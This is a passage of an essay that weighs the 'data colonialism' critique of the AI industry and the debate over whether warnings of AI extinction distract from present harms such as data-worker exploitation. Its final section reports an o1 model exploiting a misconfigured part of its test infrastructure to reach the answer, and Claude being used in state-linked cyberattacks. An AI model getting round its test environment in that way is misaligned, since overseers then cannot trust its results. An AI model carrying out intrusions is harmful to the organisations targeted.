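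The example works well against the first assumption but less well against the other two, because Salguero answered bad data with better data, hoping that people would make better decisions. It also concerns a state that collected too little data, whereas data colonialism is about companies that collect too much. In both cases somebody powerful decides what gets counted and for whose benefit, which is Ricaurte's underlying complaint.

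She then lists the areas of life in which this power operates. The list is much broader than Couldry and Mejias's focus on profit, and it can include the mines and rivers that Crawford describes.

| Dimension | What Ricaurte includes |
|---|---|
| Economy | Data extraction, data work, new markets in data |
| Politics | Companies' hold over governments, laws that cross borders |
| Knowledge | Who owns knowledge, who chooses the categories, the belief that data is neutral |
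| Being and feeling | Gender, race, language, the body, emotions, desires |
| Nature | Land, water, air, energy, biodiversity |
| Technical systems | Software, hardware, algorithms, data centres |

It is hard to think of a harm that such a long list excludes, so it is more useful as a checklist for researchers than as an explanation of why any one harm occurs.

Ricaurte takes the idea of colonisation within countries from the Mexican sociologist Pablo González Casanova. In her account, Mexican officials help foreign companies impose the data economy on Mexico by buying their services, writing the digital policies and training the workforce, and Mexican universities teach the same view of data. The government won international praise for its openness while it kept poor records of murders and disappearances. Officials also promise indigenous communities "digital inclusion" but rarely ask them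 what they want. In practice, inclusion often means connecting people the data companies couldn't reach before.

Ricaurte rejects some economists' suggestion that companies should pay people for their data as they would for any other work. She doubts that it is practical, but her main objection, which draws on the philosopher Michael Sandel, is that payment would complete the process she criticizes. It would turn a person's whole life into something for sale and formally make them a worker for the company that watches them. It would also do nothing for communities that don't want to live by the market.

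I find this argument persuasive for indigenous communities that want to be left alone, but less so for everyone else. Most people in Mexico City already use the platforms and get no money for their data. It is easier to refuse payment on principle if you earn a professor's salary. In the meantime, she offers them little except the hope of technology they control themselves.

### The quarrel over the word

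Most of the critics agree that companies take too much data but object to calling it colonialism. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord, who write about media in Latin America, pointed out in 2019 that colonialism involved brutal physical violence and data collection does not. They prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers always used many methods, and that law and science partly replaced violence as colonial rule became established. They see the core of colonialism as a few people's belief that they are entitled to the world's resources.

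This reply concedes a lot. Colonial courts could do without daily massacres partly because everyone remembered the earlier ones, and no comparable memory leads people to accept a cookie banner. Couldry and Mejias even say that the absence of violence "merely confirms" that dispossession can happen in many ways. If their thesis is supported whether or not there is violence, then violence isn't evidence either way. They would do better to say that they are using a wider definition than most people do, and to defend it.

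Couldry and Mejias respond more convincingly to another of Segura and Waisbord's points, that Latin America's weaker digital infrastructure keeps data collection from spreading there as it did in Europe and North America. They concede that the spread is uneven. But China went from very little to intense data collection in less than half a century, and American companies have been building the missing infrastructure, for instance by offering free access to a limited set of websites through Facebook's Free Basics.

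Others worry that a theory of data meant to apply everywhere will obscure the differences between places. Milan and Treré (2019), in *Big Data from the South(s)*, called for scholars to move past "universalism" and stop treating Western experience as the norm. They were sympathetic to the idea of data colonialism, but some readers took their argument as a criticism of it. Monika Halkort asked more directly for analysis of data in particular places and periods. Couldry and Mejias answer that the technology companies themselves make universal claims, and that critics have to be able to describe those claims in general terms. Doing so doesn't imply that the outcomes are the same everywhere.

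That is fair, but it does not answer Calzati's (2021) objection, in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, that they treat colonialism as having a fixed essence and neglect its material history. Defining colonialism by a belief in entitlement is open to this objection.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 that people who call every unequal international relationship "neocolonial" end up portraying former colonies as helpless victims with no history of their own. He was writing about looser uses of the term, before *The Costs of Connection* came out. Couldry and Mejias don't answer him directly, though they do insist that local resistance is varied. Ricaurte has the better answer, since the Mexicans in her article are not passive. They include officials who help to colonise their own country and a woman who keeps a fuller count than those officials do.

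Crawford shares many of Couldry and Mejias's concerns, but worried in *Atlas of AI* that talk of data colonialism could obscure historical colonialism. Couldry and Mejias say that their approach exposes that history by highlighting the continuities. That is no doubt their intention, but a reader who learns that a Belgian with a fitness tracker and a Congolese villager under Leopold II were both victims of colonialism may well take the word less seriously.

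### What "colonialism" adds

"Extraction" describes who takes something and who gets little for it, but not why the takers feel entitled to it or why people who stand to lose often help them. The history of colonialism offers an explanation for both. Colonisers described inhabited land as empty, and the legal scholar Julie Cohen has compared this with the way companies treat data as "just there" for the taking. Colonisers also justified themselves by promising progress, and companies that want more data now promise to connect the poor or to use AI for social good. Ricaurte's account of Mexican officials and universities explains how such promises can succeed without force.

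I think the argument is stronger as a claim that old colonial habits persist in a new industry than as a claim about a literal new land grab. It is also easier to test in that form. If coloniality matters, we would expect companies to treat people in former colonies worse than people elsewhere with similar incomes and legal protection. If companies treat both groups equally badly, poverty and weak law would be enough to explain the pattern, and the word "extraction" would describe it without reference to colonialism.

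The choice of word also affects what people ask for. Someone who objects to extraction may be satisfied with royalties, wages or a tax. Couldry and Mejias want more. With Juan Ortiz Freuler, they helped set up a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the Cold War states that tried to avoid both blocs. It calls for boycotts, for governments to stop using big technology companies' products, and for people to take back the data they generate. They don't think national control is enough, and cite Russia and Iran as states whose "technological sovereignty" can be as threatening as the companies.

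## Whether talk of future catastrophe hides present harm

Anyone who wants royalties, higher wages or a boycott first has to get people to listen, and many critics of the AI industry think that fear of human extinction has made this harder. Of the writers discussed so far, only Crawford clearly agrees.

### What each of them wrote

In a 2016 essay for the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford noted that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than humans had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. She called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". According to the blog Boing Boing, which quoted her at length, those problems were mainly discrimination by software used in sentencing, hiring and policing. She later wrote about mines and data work.

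In the concluding chapter of *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford treats the fear of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) as the counterpart of the hope that AI will solve every problem. She thinks both credit the technology with power that belongs to the people who own and use it. She would rather ask about "the purpose of the thing itself", as quoted in *On Tools and Ploughshares*, HASTAC's review of the chapter.

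Gray and Suri were mostly arguing against a different fear, that robots will soon take everyone's jobs. In their introduction, they name Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Google's co-founder Larry Page as leading voices of this fear, and mention panic about "summoning the demon" of AI. Musk coined that phrase while talking about an existential threat, but they use it in a passage on the end of work. They do complain that news about factory robots draws attention away from the people who tend automated systems, but they don't discuss extinction there.

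In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry (2024) write that nobody needs "hypotheticals" to foresee the long-term effects of data colonialism, because the history of colonialism already shows them. They also report that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, thinks AI's benefits are worth the risk of "destroying the world as we know it", but they take this to mean upheaval in social values and institutions rather than everyone's death. In the book's introduction, they accuse the industry of distracting people with the "cool" factor of AI that generates text and images, not with fear of AI.

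Ricaurte's main statement on AI ethics is her 2022 article *Ethics for the majority world*. In *AI Ethics for the majority world*, a talk based on the article, she objects that debates about AI ethics centre on Western societies and that industrialised countries influence the organisations leading those debates. She thinks the debates focus on biased software and leave out land, water, labour and waste, which is also a criticism of many people who study present harms. She restates the argument in *Algorithmic assemblages of power* (2025), where she doesn't discuss human extinction but does call AI "a technology for extermination" of people whom the powerful consider disposable.

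Other people made the bolder claims, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. There are at least four separate claims: that talk of future risks takes attention from present harms, that present harms deserve priority, that AI companies gain from talk of danger, and that wealthy Westerners decide which harms count. Evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Does fear of extinction use up attention?

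The distraction argument is most plausible where attention is scarce. A minister's speech or a newspaper's front page has limited space, so discussing superintelligence there may leave less room for content moderators.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out premise by premise the argument that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI causes now. In their version, it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the team is not neutral.

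Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction caused any of these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the fear. Politicians also kept working on current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues add that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown by 2023.

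This is decent evidence that interest in present harms has not collapsed. It is weaker evidence that talk of extinction does not distract from them, because interest might have grown faster without it. It also concerns harms that voters in rich countries can easily imagine suffering, such as deepfakes, and a law against deepfakes does not help a labeller in Nairobi.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the causal claim in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi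 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter, though not every study used every measure. Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction argument implies that their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings compared with the control group's.

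| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | June 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after a correction that reduces chance findings when many hypotheses are tested at once. Only the fall in perceived impact in the May study supports the distraction argument. It just missed the usual threshold after the correction and did not appear in the larger June study. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

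The experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines stop people from thinking about bias or job losses, but they can't show the effect of several years of such headlines. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a parliament has to divide limited debating time between them. The participants seem not to have thought very hard about extinction, since they rated its impact about the same as that of the immediate harms.

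*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that talk of future catastrophe distracts individuals from present harm, but leaves open whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

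Warnings of extinction may not even hold attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms more often.

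### Money and summit agendas

To measure whether research on future catastrophe takes money from work on the present harms of AI, researchers would need to know what each funder would have done otherwise. A philanthropist who pays for research on extinction might instead have supported a union of data workers, or might have bought malaria nets. The data workers lost funding only in the first case. Comparing total spending on the two causes doesn't show what funders would have done, and the public evidence on this is very thin.

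The sums Crawford wrote about in 2016 were in the millions of dollars. Investors put 25.2 billion dollars into generative AI in 2023, according to figures that Swoboda and colleagues cite. Research groups worried about superintelligence have held only a tiny share of the money that could have raised labellers' pay.

Summit agendas are easier to compare because governments publish them. The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, centred on existential risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. South Korea hosted a similar one in 2024. The Paris summit of 2025 dealt with governance. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the summits to be held in a developing country, and "inclusive growth" was one of its themes.

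Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift at the New Delhi summit from safety towards spreading AI, getting people to adopt it and using it for development. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, this shift should have left room for them. Some of that room went to related matters, but much of it went to growth. The final declaration, which 89 countries and the European Union endorsed, covers energy efficiency and wider access to AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

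DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) welcomes India's emphasis on health, farming and education as "a useful corrective" to a narrow focus on existential risk. It also reports pledges of more than 250 billion dollars for infrastructure and partnerships. Infrastructure on that scale will need land, power and water, so a summit that focuses on present needs may still lead to harm for people who live near future data centres.

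Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute that Crawford co-founded, also criticised the declaration, calling it "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) argues that the summit challenged the narrow agendas of earlier meetings, but that experts doubted it could change the course of international governance.

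One summit is weak evidence, since India had its own reasons for choosing growth. Still, it suggests that the wish to attract investment is the main thing that draws a government's attention away from present harms.

### Who should come first?

Even if talk of future catastrophe distracts nobody, present harms might deserve to come first. Ricaurte tells the story of Walter Ferguson, a calypso singer in a Costa Rican village, whose song "Computer" describes how he lost his pension after a computer indicated to officials that he had money and property. He understood what had gone wrong but couldn't get the decision reversed. Helping someone like him requires no forecast about AI, and he had far less to fall back on than the people who write the forecasts.

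Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who points out that AI already threatens low-wage workers, disabled people and many others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the danger to everyone else doesn't count until then.

People who prioritise existential risk can reply that extinction would kill the low-wage workers too. More than eight billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to over 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Such numbers are guesses, but the argument in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to critics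 of this kind of worry, doesn't need a precise figure. It relies on the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

That reply works against anyone who dismisses the risk because it is uncertain, but it doesn't settle how to spend the next pound, which also depends on how much good the pound would do. Counselling for traumatised moderators has fairly predictable benefits, while nobody can measure how far a paper on AI safety lowers the odds of extinction. Someone who accepts the 5 percent can reasonably put the moderators first if they think the research is nearly useless, but not if they think a few hundred good researchers could halve the risk.

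In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to focus on holding today's companies to account. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), harms from existing AI can also make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society that could no longer agree on basic facts because of AI-generated lies would probably handle a pandemic badly.

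### A warning that suits the companies

Executives who call their own product dangerous invite suspicion. Saying that a program could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may please investors. It also makes the executive look responsible and shifts the discussion from what workers are paid now to a machine that nobody has built. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk also encourages a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in a comment reported by Techdirt that the long-term concerns are valid but that people have repeatedly "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms.

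Swoboda and colleagues answer that industries usually play down the dangers of what they sell, as tobacco and energy companies did. It would be strange and risky for a firm that wants to escape regulation to tell politicians that its product might kill everyone. Many who signed the best-known public statement on extinction, published in 2023, were academics and others with no shares to protect. A company that profited from fear would also have less reason to silence its staff. Yet in a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator, OpenAI employees alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning the authorities about safety.

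Both sides are probably right about different kinds of talk. A vague warning about the distant future places no burden on a company and may make it look good. Newsom vetoed the California bill on catastrophic risk partly because its binding rules could burden the state's AI companies. We can find out whether a company means its warnings by looking at how it lobbies when such a bill appears. Even a cynical warning may be true, since a company's motives aren't evidence of what its software can do.

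### Whose fears are they?

Crawford's 2016 essay contains the best-known version of the charge about who decides. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator", while people who already faced discrimination had more immediate worries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the charge to whole regions, accusing wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", though it adds that nobody should play down existential risks entirely.

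Lorimer and Menzat found that influential technology commentators tend to suggest in their public statements that AI affects everybody equally. Extinction is the one harm that would. Almost every other harm in this field, from lead poisoning to unpaid searching for tasks, affects some people more than others, and a debate that starts from extinction can easily overlook this inequality.

The charge is right about who started the debate, but the fear of extinction is no longer only Western. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and others. The article warns that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems and that this could end in human extinction. But Yao is an eminent professor, so his warning does not refute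 the complaint that a privileged few choose the agenda.

Public opinion fits neither side well. International surveys have generally found people in much of Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. General nervousness is not the same as a fear of extinction, but the pattern gives some support to the idea that worrying about AI is a habit of rich countries. The pattern is equally a problem for Ricaurte's position, because Latin Americans might well vote for more AI before an end to extraction if they could set the agenda.

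Scholars outside the West also debate the risk of extinction on its merits. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, examines two of that year's best-known predictions of doom. In both, AI rapidly improves itself in an intelligence explosion, becomes superintelligent, and then pursues goals that lead it to kill people. El Louadi objects to this reasoning, taking each step in turn.

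### Rules that both camps could want

Writers who fear extinction often say that concern about future catastrophe and concern about present harm help each other. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this claim in its title. The claim is most convincing when its supporters can cite an actual rule as an example.

For example, the OpenAI employees wanted to be free to warn regulators about dangerous systems, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. A single law protecting everyone who works on an AI system, whoever employs them, could meet both demands.

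Another proposal is to slow AI development. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance and wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book on AI and global inequality, said at the New Delhi summit, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down" (Devex, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause three years earlier, for very different reasons. A slowdown would reduce demand for new data centres, though it might also leave some data workers without an income.

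The interests of the two camps do conflict in places. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and toxic material from training data may be a priority for people worried about current AI but do nothing to prevent extinction. Safety work can also add to the burden on workers, who have to read and label descriptions of abuse so that software can learn to block them. A rule that covers only the largest future models would not change these workers' daily work.

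### Is "speculative" still the right word?

In 2019 Gray and Suri wrote that AI "is simply not as smart as most people hope or fear". That was a fair description of software that struggled to tell a thumb from a penis, one of their examples. Many people who called the risk of extinction a distraction relied on a similar premise. If the danger requires machines that can plan, deceive and break into computers, and no such machines exist, then worrying about them seems frivolous.

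That premise has become much harder to defend, because AI models have since done things that no chatbot could have done when Crawford wrote her essay. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had been given a hacking test in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test's own infrastructure, used it to launch a new copy of the target, and read the answer from it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

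Neither incident came close to overpowering humanity. In the first, the model was looking for the answer it had been told to find, though it took a route nobody intended, and in the second, people chose the targets. Neither is much evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Extinction can still fairly be called speculative, but AI that can plan and carry out an attack on a computer network no longer can. The organisations that were broken into have already been harmed.

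None of this changes the evidence about material harms. People documented Joan's four dollars an hour, the acidic water from rare earth refining and the moderators' trauma without assuming anything about how capable AI would become. Better AI may change who does the data work and will probably need more electricity, but the earlier damage will still have happened. Evidence of these harms also gives no reason to think that AI is safe.
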